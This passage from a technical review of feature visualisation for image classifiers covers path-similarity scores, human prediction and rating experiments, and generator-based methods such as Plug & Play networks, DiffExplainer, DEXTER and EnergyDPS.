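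Tagade and Rumbelow also tested whether prototypes help to predict a network's mistakes. The "academic gown" prototype prominently showed a light-skinned face, so they predicted that ResNet-18 would recognise gowns better on lighter-skinned people. Its accuracy was 72.5% for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people, but with about 50 photographs in each group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The evidence for their second prediction was stronger. The "mortarboard" prototype had a much weaker face than the gown prototype, which suggested that a face would shift the network's output from "mortarboard" towards "academic gown". Accuracy on mortarboards was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. These predictions are useful, but Tagade and Rumbelow did not check whether visualisations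 with worse path similarity would have led to the same ones.

### How a score can exceed 1

It seems odd that a synthetic image could resemble photographs more than photographs resemble one another. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that each photograph of a class produces the activations

aᵢ = m + eᵢ,

where m is a pattern that all photographs of the class share, and eᵢ is independent noise from the pose, the lighting and the background. Let m and eᵢ have the same variance across the neurons of a layer. Half of each photograph's variance is then shared, so two photographs correlate at 0.5. An image that produces m alone correlates with each photograph at 1/√2, or about 0.71. If photographs from different classes correlate at 0.2, its score is (0.71 − 0.2)/(0.5 − 0.2) = 1.7.

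That image scores high because it lacks everything that distinguishes one photograph from another. A score above 1 can therefore mean that an image is prototypical, and a photographic image should score about 1. VITAL's images are probably prototypical, since they lie at the centre of their class's cluster.

Comparing images with an average, as Tagade and Rumbelow did, favours prototypical images even more. In the model, averaging 100 photographs nearly cancels their noise, so m correlates with the average at more than 0.99, while a single photograph correlates with it at about 0.71. The real prototypes reached only about 0.55, against 0.50 for photographs, so most of the variation in the prototypes' activations must come from something other than the shared pattern.

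Path similarity doesn't measure whether that remainder is natural. Suppose a visualisation produces activations m + u, where u comes from artefacts that no photograph contains and has the same variance as m. These activations correlate with each photograph's at 0.5, as another photograph's would, so the visualisation scores 1 and passes the check even though the network doesn't process it like a photograph.

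Two additions would improve this comparison. Correlating the visualisations of a class with one another would show whether they are too uniform, because two images that produce only m have a correlation of 1, while two photographs have a correlation of 0.5. Training a classifier on a layer's activations instead of on pixels could detect u.

A prototypical image may also omit something important that few photographs contain. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest to find trojans, which are flaws planted in a network so that a particular trigger causes a wrong classification. One trojan could make the network classify a picture containing a spoon as a lawn mower. Tagade and Rumbelow entered with prototype generation and found that maximising the logit tended to hide the triggers behind stronger, ordinary features of the class.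 Changing the objective to a cosine similarity weakened this tendency but did not eliminate it. They correctly guessed three of the four secret triggers, while two other entries found all four. The network has learned the triggers just as it has learned the ordinary features, but an image could match photographs of lawn mowers in every layer without containing a spoon.

### Reaching the same activations by another route

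If two images produce identical activations in one layer, they agree in all later layers, because the later layers compute their values from that one. Images can also differ in early layers and still agree in later ones, so agreement near the output is weak evidence that the network processed them along the same path. Geirhos and colleagues make this point about the rise in their curve.

*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports an extreme example, in which images optimised from white canvases stayed mostly empty and looked nothing like the target to a person. Yet an image encoder's final representation of them was very similar to that of real pictures of the target. When the experimenters blended a blank canvas, an optimised image and a real one into each other, the similarity did not change steadily, which they took as a sign of two separate routes to the same representation.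 The blends are weaker evidence than the optimised images, because a mixture of two pictures is itself unnatural.

Comparisons that use only final features would miss this kind of difference. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), a study of networks that classify tissue samples, measures how far its visualisations are from real images of each class. Its Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the real images, uses only the final features because of memory limits. A low distance therefore doesn't show whether the visualisations resemble real images in the early and middle layers.

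Even agreement in every layer is only a correlation. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), which uses layer-by-layer matching to evaluate methods that highlight important pixels, treats similar activations as evidence that the network's internal state has been preserved. It uses a separate intervention to show that the output depends on particular activations. A similar test for feature visualisations would suppress the units that matter most for photographs of a class and measure whether the class logit falls as much for the visualisation as for a photograph.

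### Transformers and generated images

All the path-similarity scores above come from convolutional networks. The check depends on the assumption that photographs of the same class activate similar units, which also seems to hold in vision transformers. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) traces the most influential neurons through the layers of ViT-B-16. Photographs of one class tended to share these neurons, and classes with similar meanings had similar paths.

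*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) uses a stricter definition of a path, as the set of connections that produce a given behaviour. It measures overlap as the number of connections that two sets share, divided by the number in either set. In OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the circuits for two breeds of corgi overlapped much more than those for a corgi and a revolver. Repeated runs for the same class did not give identical circuits, so a comparison of visualisations with photographs would again need a same-class baseline. Both studies used only photographs, so they show that the check makes sense for transformers, but not how well visualisations would score on it.

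Generated images that look like photographs can still produce different activations. Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, paired 793 photographs of scenes with images from the generator Stable Diffusion. They made one set from a text prompt listing the objects in the photograph, and another from the photograph and a prompt together. They compared the 64 neurons of the last hidden layer in a version of InceptionV3 trained to recognise scenes.

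Sen Sarma and colleagues counted a neuron as active if it reached at least 80% of its highest value over all the photographs. When images were generated from text prompts, the number of active neurons differed in 402 pairs, and the photograph had more in 60% of those. When the photograph also guided generation, the number differed in 348 pairs, and the photograph had more in 68%. Surprisingly, the images closer to the originals differed more consistently, but the two sets came from different versions of the generator. They report that blur and JPEG compression do not fully explain the differences, and that a newer generator, FLUX.1, gave comparable results.

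The study's most striking result is less convincing. Among neurons that were strongly active for the photograph, activation was lower for the generated image in 92% to 96% of cases. But choosing neurons because they were unusually active for one image almost guarantees that they will be less active for any other, including a second photograph of a similar scene. Among neurons chosen because their labels matched an object in the photograph, the figures were 66% and 74%. Some of even this smaller difference may be ordinary variation between images, since the study has no baseline of paired photographs. The rescaling in path similarity provides such a baseline, and applying it to generated images would show how much of the difference comes from the generator.

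## Testing what people learn from each kind of image

People make feature visualisations to find out what a unit responds to, but none of the measures so far involves a viewer. Researchers have used two kinds of test to see how well people learn this from images. In a prediction test, participants study reference images for a unit and then predict its response to new images, and researchers check each answer against the network's activations. In a rating test, participants judge how clear an image is or how well it fits a label, or they say what they think it shows. Rating tests are easier to run, but researchers don't check the answers against the network.

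### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues designed the prediction test that most later work builds on. A trial goes as follows:

1. One side of the screen shows nine images that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1. The other side shows nine that activate it as little as possible.
2. Two new photographs appear in the middle. Out of 50,000 photographs, one is among the 20 that activate the channel least, and the other ranks between 91st and 110th from the top.
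3. The participant chooses the photograph that they think activates the channel strongly, and gives their confidence on a scale of 1 to 3.
4. The screen shows the right answer.

The reference images in step 1 were either all photographs or all visualisations made with the method of Olah and colleagues. For the second group of nine visualisations, the program minimised the activation instead of maximising it. A third condition had no reference images.

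Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took the test on 45 channels from nine layers. They chose correctly in 92 ± 2% of trials with photographs and in 82 ± 4% with visualisations (the ranges are two standard errors). Without reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs than with visualisations, and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

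A second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them with no expertise, and covered 80 channels. Borowski and colleagues varied the number of reference images and sometimes left out the weakly activating ones. When shown only one strongly activating image, participants scored 73 ± 4% with a photograph and 64 ± 5% with a visualisation. With the full set of 18 images, they scored 91 ± 3% and 72 ± 4%. Participants did better with photographs in all four arrangements. Experts and lay people performed about equally well, and in the first experiment scores were similar for random channels and channels hand-picked for their clear visualisations.

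Photographs were not better for every channel. For one channel, nine of the ten participants in the first experiment answered correctly with photographs and only four with visualisations. For another, it was the other way round. Ten answers per channel are too few to say much about any one channel, but these differences are larger than the average difference between the two kinds of image.

The realism gap may not explain the whole difference of about ten percentage points in accuracy, because the photographs had other advantages. Participants were choosing between two photographs, so photographic references resembled the right answer in style, background and strength of activation. If a unit responds to beaks and its top photographs all contain grass, a participant can pick the right photograph by looking for grass. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that people mostly want to explain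 how networks respond to natural images, but this doesn't tell us which advantage mattered. The visualisations' much higher activation may also have mattered. Borowski and colleagues made activation-matched versions but did not test them on people, and these versions had low contrast and hardly resembled meaningful features.

The scores also don't measure how well people would do in ordinary use. Borowski and colleagues chose the two photographs from opposite extremes of the channel's activation range to measure the best possible performance. Accuracy would probably fall for photographs with more similar activations.

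### Covering part of an image

Supporters of feature visualisation expect it to isolate the cause of a unit's response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and covered part of each with a plain square, 90 pixels wide. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants saw nine reference images and chose the copy that they thought activated the channel more.

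Anyone who knows that the channel responds to a dog's eye rather than its whole head should choose the copy in which the eye is visible. Looking for grass no longer helps, because both copies come from the same photograph.

Zimmermann and colleagues recruited 50 people online for each kind of reference. Each person did 18 trials. Two of the researchers, who knew the task well, also answered every trial. The ranges are again two standard errors.

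| Reference images | Online participants | Two of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Nine visualisations | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% |
| Nine photographs | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% |
| Five photographs and four visualisations | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% |

Among the online participants, only the group without references differed significantly from the others. Visualisations therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Even the blurred photographs, which highlighted the most important part of each image, helped no more.

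The group without references did better than chance because sensible guesses are often right. Choosing the copy in which the square hides less of the main object was correct in 63% of trials, and so was choosing the copy in which it hides an area of lower contrast. Neither rule uses information about the unit, yet both were within four percentage points of the accuracy of people who had nine reference images.

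Photographs no longer had the clear lead they had in the earlier test. One likely reason is that some of that lead came from the background and general appearance of the photographs, which didn't help when both choices were copies of one image. The online setting doesn't explain the change, since Zimmermann and colleagues repeated part of the earlier test online and photographs again did better. But the new test was also harder, and people were close to chance on many units, so it could easily miss a real difference of a few points. A fixed square is also a crude way to remove a feature, and accuracy tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation.

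People used the two kinds of image differently, even though their accuracy was equal. Zimmermann and colleagues measured how often two participants gave the same answer, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.33 for people who saw photographs, 0.28 for people who saw no references, and 0.14 for people who saw visualisations. The visualisations evidently gave different people different ideas about what a unit responds to.

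### Right answers by elimination

In the two-choice task of Borowski and colleagues, a participant can sometimes find the right answer without understanding the unit. If the nine weakly activating images all show corn and so does one of the two photographs, the other must be the right answer. A few of the original participants mentioned using this strategy. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this strategy matters.

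The researchers kept the weakly activating images but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs contain little or no information about what the unit responds to, so participants who relied on understanding the unit should have scored 50%. For units of ResNet-50, 62 people scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For units of ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, 46 people scored 53.6% over 1,840 trials (51.3% to 55.9%).

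Answering by elimination weakens any conclusion that depends on the absolute scores. A score of 80% is 30 points above chance, but for some networks up to a third of that margin may come from elimination.

It also makes rankings of networks less reliable, because the size of the effect varies between networks. In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the two-choice task to compare nine networks. ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's new baseline and conclude that the order reverses, because ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 about 26.

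The reversal depends on how one makes the correction, however. Suppose that elimination settles some trials, and that understanding the unit settles a certain share of the remaining ones. That share is

(score − baseline) / (100 − baseline),

which is 23/40 = 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 26.4/46.4 = 56.9% for ViT-B/32. On this calculation the two networks are practically tied. The control shows that the original ranking is unreliable, but it does not establish the opposite one.

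The comparison of photographs with visualisations is more reliable because it concerns the same units. Elimination could have changed which kind of reference did better only if it helped more with one than with the other. It may have done so, because the weakly activating images in the visualisation condition were visualisations too, and it is probably harder to match a photograph of corn to a synthetic image than to nine other photographs of corn. If elimination alone gave 60% with photographs and 50% with visualisations, subtracting these baselines from 92% and 82% would leave 32 points in both cases, so photographs would have no advantage. The other correction, which divides those 32 points by the points available above each baseline, would still favour photographs, by 80% to 64%.

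The trials with a single reference image avoid this problem because they included no weakly activating images that participants could use to eliminate a photograph. Photographs still led by 73% to 64%, which is the best evidence that they help people more in this task, although the task still favours references that look like the answer. The control also does not affect the experiment with covered photographs, which used no weakly activating images and measured its own baseline without references.

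### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues propose two replacement tasks in which there is no wrong photograph to eliminate. In both, participants see a MACO visualisation of a sparse autoencoder feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps of where it is active in those photographs. They then do one of two things:

- **Pointing:** they click on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to be active. The score depends on how active the feature is there compared with the rest of the image, and a click on a place of average activation scores 50 out of 100.
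- **Describing:** they write a short description of the feature and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. One model measures how well the description fits the photographs, and another measures how similar different people's descriptions are.

After quality checks, Colin and colleagues analysed answers from 377 people about features of six vision transformers. Median pointing scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images. As in the 2023 comparison, people did not understand features better when they came from networks that classified images better. But with only six networks, the study could detect only a very strong relationship.

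Pointing is a prediction test, but this experiment doesn't show which kind of image helped, because every participant saw the visualisation and the photographs together. A simple way to find out would be to give one group only the visualisation and another only the photographs.

The pointing score also depends on the heatmap method, because clicks are scored against the new photograph's heatmap. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with a different heatmap method, the top score fell from 86 to 74, but the order of the networks stayed broadly similar.

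### A test with accentuated photographs

The human experiment in *Feature Accentuation* kept the two-choice format but made it much harder to answer by elimination. Accentuation alters a photograph to raise a unit's activation. Hamblin and colleagues tested whether this helps people understand unusual cases, in which a photograph activates a unit for no obvious reason.

The experiment tested 50 units in one layer of InceptionV1. Each unit's target image activated it strongly but was very different from the unit's top photograph, as measured by the layer's other activations. Participants chose between two crops from other photographs. The crops were about equally similar to the target, but one activated the unit strongly and the other not at all. Each participant saw one of three explanations, with just under 100 people in each group.

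| Explanation | Correct answers (± one standard error) | Units for which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Accentuated target | 58.4 ± 5.0% | 22 |
| Top photograph | 55.9 ± 5.0% | 14 |
| None | 50.3 ± 5.1% | 17 |

The group without an explanation scored almost exactly 50%, so participants could tell little about the correct answer from the two crops alone. This task is therefore a cleaner test than the original two-choice task.

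The results are much less clear. Accentuation scored 2.5 points higher than the top photograph, but that difference has a standard error of about 7 points. Hamblin and colleagues report that accentuation was significantly better (p = 0.021), but the errors in their table do not support this. Even the 8.1-point lead over no explanation is only slightly more than one standard error. All three conditions used the same 50 units, so comparing them unit by unit might reduce the error, but the paper describes an ordinary two-sample test.

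The choice of photograph also favoured accentuation. Hamblin and colleagues picked targets that were unlike the top photograph, because these are the cases accentuation is meant for. A different photograph that both activated the unit and resembled the target would have been harder to beat. The experiment therefore does not show whether altering a photograph helps more than finding a better one.

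### Ratings of newer visualisations

Rating tests show much larger differences between methods. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 volunteers to judge images made with VITAL, which matches the activations of real photographs, and images made with competing methods. The study had three parts:

1. Participants saw the name of a class and rated how well each visualisation reflected it, from 1 to 5. There were ten classes.
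2. For ten hidden units, they rated how well visualisations made with VITAL and MACO reflected image crops that strongly activated the unit.
3. They named or briefly described nine class visualisations without seeing the label. A language model then measured how close each answer was to the true class name.

In the first two parts, VITAL's images received ratings of 4 or 5 about ten times as often as the other images. In the third part, the median similarity to the true name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. VITAL's weakest images scored close to 0.5, and the other methods' weakest images scored about 0.25.

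The differences are large, and people clearly find VITAL's images easier to recognise. It is less clear whether they learn more about the network. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that the first part reveals what the image should show. The second part measures how well an image matches strongly activating crops, but VITAL uses such crops to make the image, so a good match is partly a result of the method. The third part is the most demanding, but VITAL also gets its information about a class from photographs of that class. A participant may correctly name an espresso because the photographs showed espressos, even if the network's espresso unit responds mainly to the saucer.

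Zhou and colleagues used ratings to test EnergyDPS, their method of steering an image generator with a unit's activation. They compared it with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes a generator produce activating images. The raters were four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite. For each of 100 DINOv3 features, raters saw four images from each method without knowing which method made them. They described what the images had in common and scored them from 1 to 4, with higher scores for clearer shared concepts and more informative images.

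| Method | Four people | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-flash-lite | Variance of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 | 0.292 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 | 0.264 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 | 0.251 |

Raters scored EnergyDPS images almost a full point higher for clarity than images from either competitor. All three methods produced similar activations, so stronger activation can't explain the difference. The last column measures how much the raters' descriptions varied, with more weight on descriptions of images they found clear. EnergyDPS has a much smaller advantage here. Its variance is about 14% lower than MACO's and only 5% lower than DiffExplainer's, so raters agreed only slightly more about what its images meant.

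The AI raters agreed with the people about which method was best, but not about the other two. Gemini-3-flash-lite scored MACO well above DiffExplainer, while the people rated them almost the same. Zhou and colleagues call this a pilot study, and four people are too few to represent viewers in general. The study also didn't include real photographs, the references that have done best in prediction tests, so the scores don't show how close EnergyDPS comes to them.

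### Why a higher rating does not mean better prediction

Suppose a unit responds to beaks, and a generator produces four sharp pictures of whole birds. Raters would probably score the pictures highly and describe them as "birds". Now suppose people see two copies of a bird photograph, one with the beak covered and one with the body covered, and must choose which activates the unit more. Someone who had learned "birds" might well wrongly choose the copy with the beak covered, since the body is most of the bird. A crude picture of disconnected beaks would get a low rating but lead to the right choice.

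A smaller study by Görgün and colleagues shows that ratings and prediction tests can give different impressions of the same methods. Much as Zimmermann and colleagues had done, they asked 42 people to predict the effect of covering parts of an image, for four class outputs and nine hidden units of ResNet50. For the class outputs, everyone answered correctly with both VITAL's and DeepInversion's images, although DeepInversion's had done worse in the ratings. People gave 39 right answers out of 42 (92.9%) with MACO's images and 38 (90.5%) with images from the Fourier-based method of Olah and colleagues, so VITAL led MACO by three answers.

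For the hidden units, participants were right in 95.2% of cases with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier-based method. VITAL may well have a real advantage, but it is far smaller than the tenfold difference in high ratings. Scores this close to 100% also leave little room for differences to appear. These scores are much higher than the 67% that Zimmermann and colleagues found, so the trials were probably easier. Without a group that saw no references, we can't tell how many answers people could have guessed. Görgün and colleagues report no results for photographs.

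People's confidence that they understand a feature can't reliably replace a prediction test either. In Colin and colleagues' describing task, participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, averaging 3.68 out of 5. Yet DINOv2 had the lowest pointing score of the six networks, and people agreed least about what its features meant. Across the networks, confidence correlated only weakly with how well the descriptions fitted the photographs (rank correlation 0.34) and with how much people agreed (0.30).

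In the first experiment of Borowski and colleagues, photographs made people both more confident and more accurate, so confidence is not always misleading. But the same participants also rated, from −100 to +100, how intuitive the visualisations of three channels were as explanations of photographs. These ratings varied widely and averaged near zero, even though the channels had been hand-picked for clarity and the participants predicted correctly in 82% of the main trials with visualisations. Several said their first gut feeling about a visualisation was more reliable than careful study.

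Zhou and colleagues report only ratings for EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer. An experiment could test whether the more natural images also help people predict activations. Separate groups would see EnergyDPS images, MACO images, photographs or no reference images, with activations matched across the three kinds of image, and every group would judge the same pairs of partly covered photographs.

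## Using an image generator to make visualisations realistic

EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer both use a generative prior, an image generator trained on photographs. The program searches among the generator's inputs or steers how the generator makes an image, so the generator limits how the pixels can change.

If G(h) is the image that a generator makes from an input h, the search becomes

h* = argmax s(G(h)) − λR(h),

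where s is the unit's activation, as before, and R now penalises unusual inputs instead of unusual images. To improve h, the program works out how the activation would change with each pixel, and then how each pixel would change with each part of h. The second calculation removes most of the noise. Suppose a generator has only one input, which sets the brightness of the whole image, and the unit would respond more strongly if neighbouring pixels became alternately lighter and darker. Changing the input moves all the pixels in the same direction, so the gains and losses cancel and the input stays where it is. Real generators have thousands of inputs, but the same cancellation affects any pattern they can't draw.

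### A generator that rebuilds photographs

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used a generator that rebuilds ImageNet photographs from a compressed code. The code is the list of 4,096 activations in fc6, a late layer of CaffeNet. A 227 by 227 colour image has 154,587 values, about 38 times as many as the code.

During training, the generator's rebuilt image had to match the original pixel by pixel, cause similar activations in CaffeNet, and fool a discriminator, a second network that was learning at the same time to tell generated images from real ones. Generators trained against a discriminator are known as generative adversarial networks (GANs). Without a discriminator, the images tend to be blurry, because many slightly different photographs can have nearly the same code, and the safest guess at the pixels is an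 average of them. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* trained a similar generator without a discriminator, and the images were indeed blurrier.

To visualise a unit with the finished generator:

1. Start with a random code.
2. Turn the code into an image and run the studied network on it.
3. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation, back through the studied network and the generator, to each number in the code.
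4. Adjust the code slightly. The weights of both networks stay fixed.
5. Move any number that has left its natural range back to the nearest limit, and return to step 2.

Step 5 is necessary because the generator was trained only on the codes of real photographs, and its output for very different codes may look like anything. Nguyen and colleagues ran the validation photographs through CaffeNet and measured the standard deviation σ of each number in the code. They restricted each number to between 0 and 3σ, which improved the images substantially. They also added a small penalty on the length of the code, with λ = 0.005. The 0 to 3σ limits apply to each number separately, so the search can still combine values that never occur together in a photograph.

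The layer that the codes came from made a large difference to the images. Codes from CaffeNet's convolutional layers produced images that repeated the same fragment many times, much like those from older methods. Each number in a convolutional code describes one small region, so no number determines whether the picture contains one robin or four. Each number in an fc6 code depends on the whole image, and changing one can alter an object's size or position consistently. The convolutional codes are also much longer, which may make them harder to optimise.

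The resulting images had natural colours, sharp textures and often a single complete object, such as a table lamp in the middle of the frame or a lawn mower on grass. Many dog classes still produced patches of fur without a whole dog, and the method drew faces poorly when visualising hidden units. For each image they checked, Nguyen and colleagues looked up the closest training photographs of the same class, both by pixels and by CaffeNet's activations, and found no sign that the generator had copied them. The generator could also draw things outside its training classes, producing convincing scenes when they visualised a network trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene.

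The evidence for this improvement is visual, because the 2016 paper has no numerical measure of realism. Nguyen and colleagues tried random combinations of settings and kept those that gave the best-looking images, so the published examples show the method at its best. They found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was.

The images were also best when the studied network was CaffeNet itself, worse for GoogLeNet, and worst for a 50-layer ResNet. The generator may work best with networks that resemble the one whose codes it was trained on, or gradients may deteriorate as they pass through a deeper network. Either way, a less realistic image of a ResNet unit is not good evidence that the ResNet has learned less natural features.

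### Plug and Play networks

The 2016 method often produced nearly the same picture from different random starts. For "cardoon", a relative of the artichoke, it repeatedly produced close-ups of a few flowers on a green background. These resembled the nine photographs that activate the cardoon unit most, but random photographs of cardoons are far more varied.

Four of the same researchers, working with Yoshua Bengio, addressed this in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*. Their method treats visualisation as sampling from a distribution instead of looking for one best image. Each step changes the code by

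hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + ε₁(D(hₜ) − hₜ) + ε₂ ∂log p(c | G(hₜ))/∂hₜ + noise,

where p(c | G(hₜ)) is the probability that the studied network gives to class c. The first added term makes the code more realistic, the second makes the network more confident of the class, and the noise, with standard deviation ε₃, lets the search wander. For a hidden unit, the activation of that unit takes the place of the class.

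The second term uses the logarithm of the probability. Earlier researchers maximised the probability p itself and got poor pictures, partly because the gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p. At the start of a search among 1,000 classes, p may be about 0.001, so the gradient is 1,000 times smaller and the search barely moves. Maximising log p removes that factor and, unlike maximising the logit, still favours images that distinguish the class from similar ones.

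D in the realism term is a denoising autoencoder, a network that receives a code with random noise added and tries to restore the original. Its corrections point towards more probable codes. If the noise has a small standard deviation σ, then

(D(h) − h)/σ² ≈ ∂log p(h)/∂h.

To see why, suppose each code is a single number, natural codes follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ is 0.1. The best guess at the original code, given a noisy code h, is h/1.01, so a code of 2 becomes about 1.98. Dividing the change of −0.0198 by σ², or 0.01, gives −1.98, close to the true gradient of −2. The autoencoder therefore shows which direction makes a code more realistic, even though nobody can write down the distribution of natural codes.

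Finding an autoencoder that worked took several attempts. One that operated directly on pixels gave images that became blurrier over time and hardly changed over hundreds of steps. A separate seven-layer autoencoder for fc6 codes gave results much like those of the 2016 method. The best version needed no extra network. It turned the code into an image with the generator, ran CaffeNet's close relative AlexNet on that image, and read off the new fc6 code. This round trip should return nearly the same code if the generator can make a realistic image from it, and otherwise tends to replace the code with a more natural one.

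The images became more varied. For "volcano", they included dormant and erupting mountains, with forests or glaciers below and skies from midday blue to black. For a hidden unit that earlier researchers had called a face detector, the method produced human faces, dog faces and masks, but also houses whose windows looked like eye sockets. The nine photographs that activate the unit most strongly could easily include no houses.

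The published settings fit the sampling theory only loosely. An exact sampler of this kind would give the gradients for realism and class equal weight, and a step size of 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The best version used ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷. Noise that small disappears in rounding when a computer adds it to a number near 1, so the extra variety can't have come from the noise. It more likely came from the realism term, which was the main difference from the 2016 method. In practice the method is closer to activation maximisation with a slight correction than to true sampling.

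The paper compares the variety of the two methods only by eye, but its measurements show a considerable gap between the new images and photographs in both recognisability and variety. An Inception classifier that was not used to make the images identified the correct class for 59.6% of them and 76.1% of validation photographs. Structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images, averaged 0.23 between generated images of the same class and 0.10 between photographs of the same class. For 829 of the 1,000 classes, the generated images were more varied than photographs of ImageNet's least varied class.

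### Searching for a prompt

More recent methods use diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to images and the model learns to remove it. To make a new image, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time until a picture remains. A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion also receives a prompt, which influences every step. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a decoder then turns into pixels.

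A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, beginning with one vector for each word or piece of a word. In Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, some of these vectors are free to take any value, and gradient ascent adjusts them until the generated images excite the unit:

t* = argmax E[s(G(z, t))].

Here t stands for the free vectors, z is the static that the diffusion model starts from, and E is the average over different samples of static. For a class output, Pennisi and colleagues maximise the logarithm of the class's probability instead. They can also fix part of the prompt, for instance by starting it with "the shape of" to direct the search towards shapes.

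To make this search practical, DiffExplainer uses a latent consistency model, a faster version of diffusion that needs fewer than ten steps. Ordinary diffusion can take hundreds, and the gradient has to pass back through all of them. DiffExplainer also draws new static at every round of the optimisation, because with the same static each time, the vectors would fit that one starting point and stop working for others. The finished prompt can produce as many different images as the user wants, which no method that optimises a single image can do.

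The images do not always show the object the class is named after. For the "padlock" output of a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial attacks, DiffExplainer produced a wooden pattern with no padlock. An image can therefore look realistic because of the generator and still reveal that the network relies on an object's usual surroundings.

The free vectors usually don't correspond to actual words, so nobody can read the finished prompt. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, search for real words instead. Their method uses BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, and a template such as "a picture of a … with … and …". The program works as follows:

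1. Put one adjustable vector of 768 numbers in front of the template, which influences the words that BERT chooses.
2. Let BERT fill in the blanks, using a technique that allows gradients to pass through the choice of a word.
3. Give the completed sentence to Stable Diffusion and run the studied network on the image.
4. Change the adjustable vector to raise the activation, and return to step 2.

The gradient is very weak after passing back through the classifier, the diffusion model and BERT. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore keep track of the word with the best average result so far in each blank, and reward BERT for choosing it again. With several blanks, this reward raised the average number of generated images that the classifier assigned to the intended class from 12 out of 100 to 75.

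Carnemolla and colleagues also compared DEXTER's prompts with simpler ones for 30 ImageNet classes. Human annotators had previously examined the five most important late-layer features for each class in a robust ResNet-50. All five features showed the object itself in half of the classes and something else in the other half. For "dog sled", for example, none of the features included a sled. The table gives the average number of images out of 100 that the classifier assigned to the class.

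| Prompt | Classes whose features show the object | Classes whose features show something else |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 86.4 | 43.1 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 78.5 | 41.2 |
| Caption derived from DiffExplainer | 47.7 | 33.2 |
| DEXTER | 87.9 | 63.0 |

When the network relies on the object itself, using the class name as the prompt works almost as well as ten minutes of optimisation. DEXTER's advantage is in the other classes, where the network relies on something that isn't in the name. The results varied widely between classes, and with only 15 in each group, the lead of 20 images could partly be due to chance. The test in the DiffExplainer row is also harsh on that method, because a caption can't hold all the information in the method's free vectors.

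Diffusion models made the images more polished. CLIP-IQA, a no-reference quality score, is the probability that CLIP matches an image with "Good photo." instead of "Bad photo." DEXTER's images averaged 0.94 and DiffExplainer's 0.89, compared with 0.74 for the 2016 generator. But an older method with hand-written penalties, including total variation, also scored higher than the 2016 generator, at 0.82. This is hard to reconcile with Nguyen and colleagues' 2019 survey, which found the colours and overall structure of the 2016 generator's images more natural than those of earlier methods. CLIP-IQA may reward something other than realism, such as smoothness. It is also not fully independent of the diffusion models, because Stable Diffusion processes its prompts with CLIP's text encoder.

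Prompts have a more basic limitation for hidden units, because many of these units respond to patterns that have no name. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* calls this an information bottleneck. Its version of DiffExplainer searched over five free vectors, each with 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.5. That makes 3,840 numbers, slightly fewer than the fc6 code has. The fc6 code determines the whole image, whereas the prompt leaves much of it to the starting static. If no prompt reliably produces the right patterns, the optimiser ends up with a different set of images that excites the unit.

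Restricting the prompt to real words makes the limitation worse. For one DINOv3 feature that seemed to respond to wing-like shapes, Zhou and colleagues found that DEXTER's images reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. They report this for a single feature, and DEXTER's developers had designed and tested it mainly for classifiers. Still, it is a clear case of a realistic image failing to show what the unit responds to.

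### Steering a diffusion model directly

EnergyDPS, which Zhou and colleagues published in May 2026, needs no prompt. It uses the unit's activation to steer the diffusion model as the model removes noise. Its name comes from diffusion posterior sampling, an existing technique for guiding a diffusion model towards images that meet some condition.

Training gives the diffusion model examples of the form

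xᵢ = √aᵢ · x₀ + √(1 − aᵢ) · noise,

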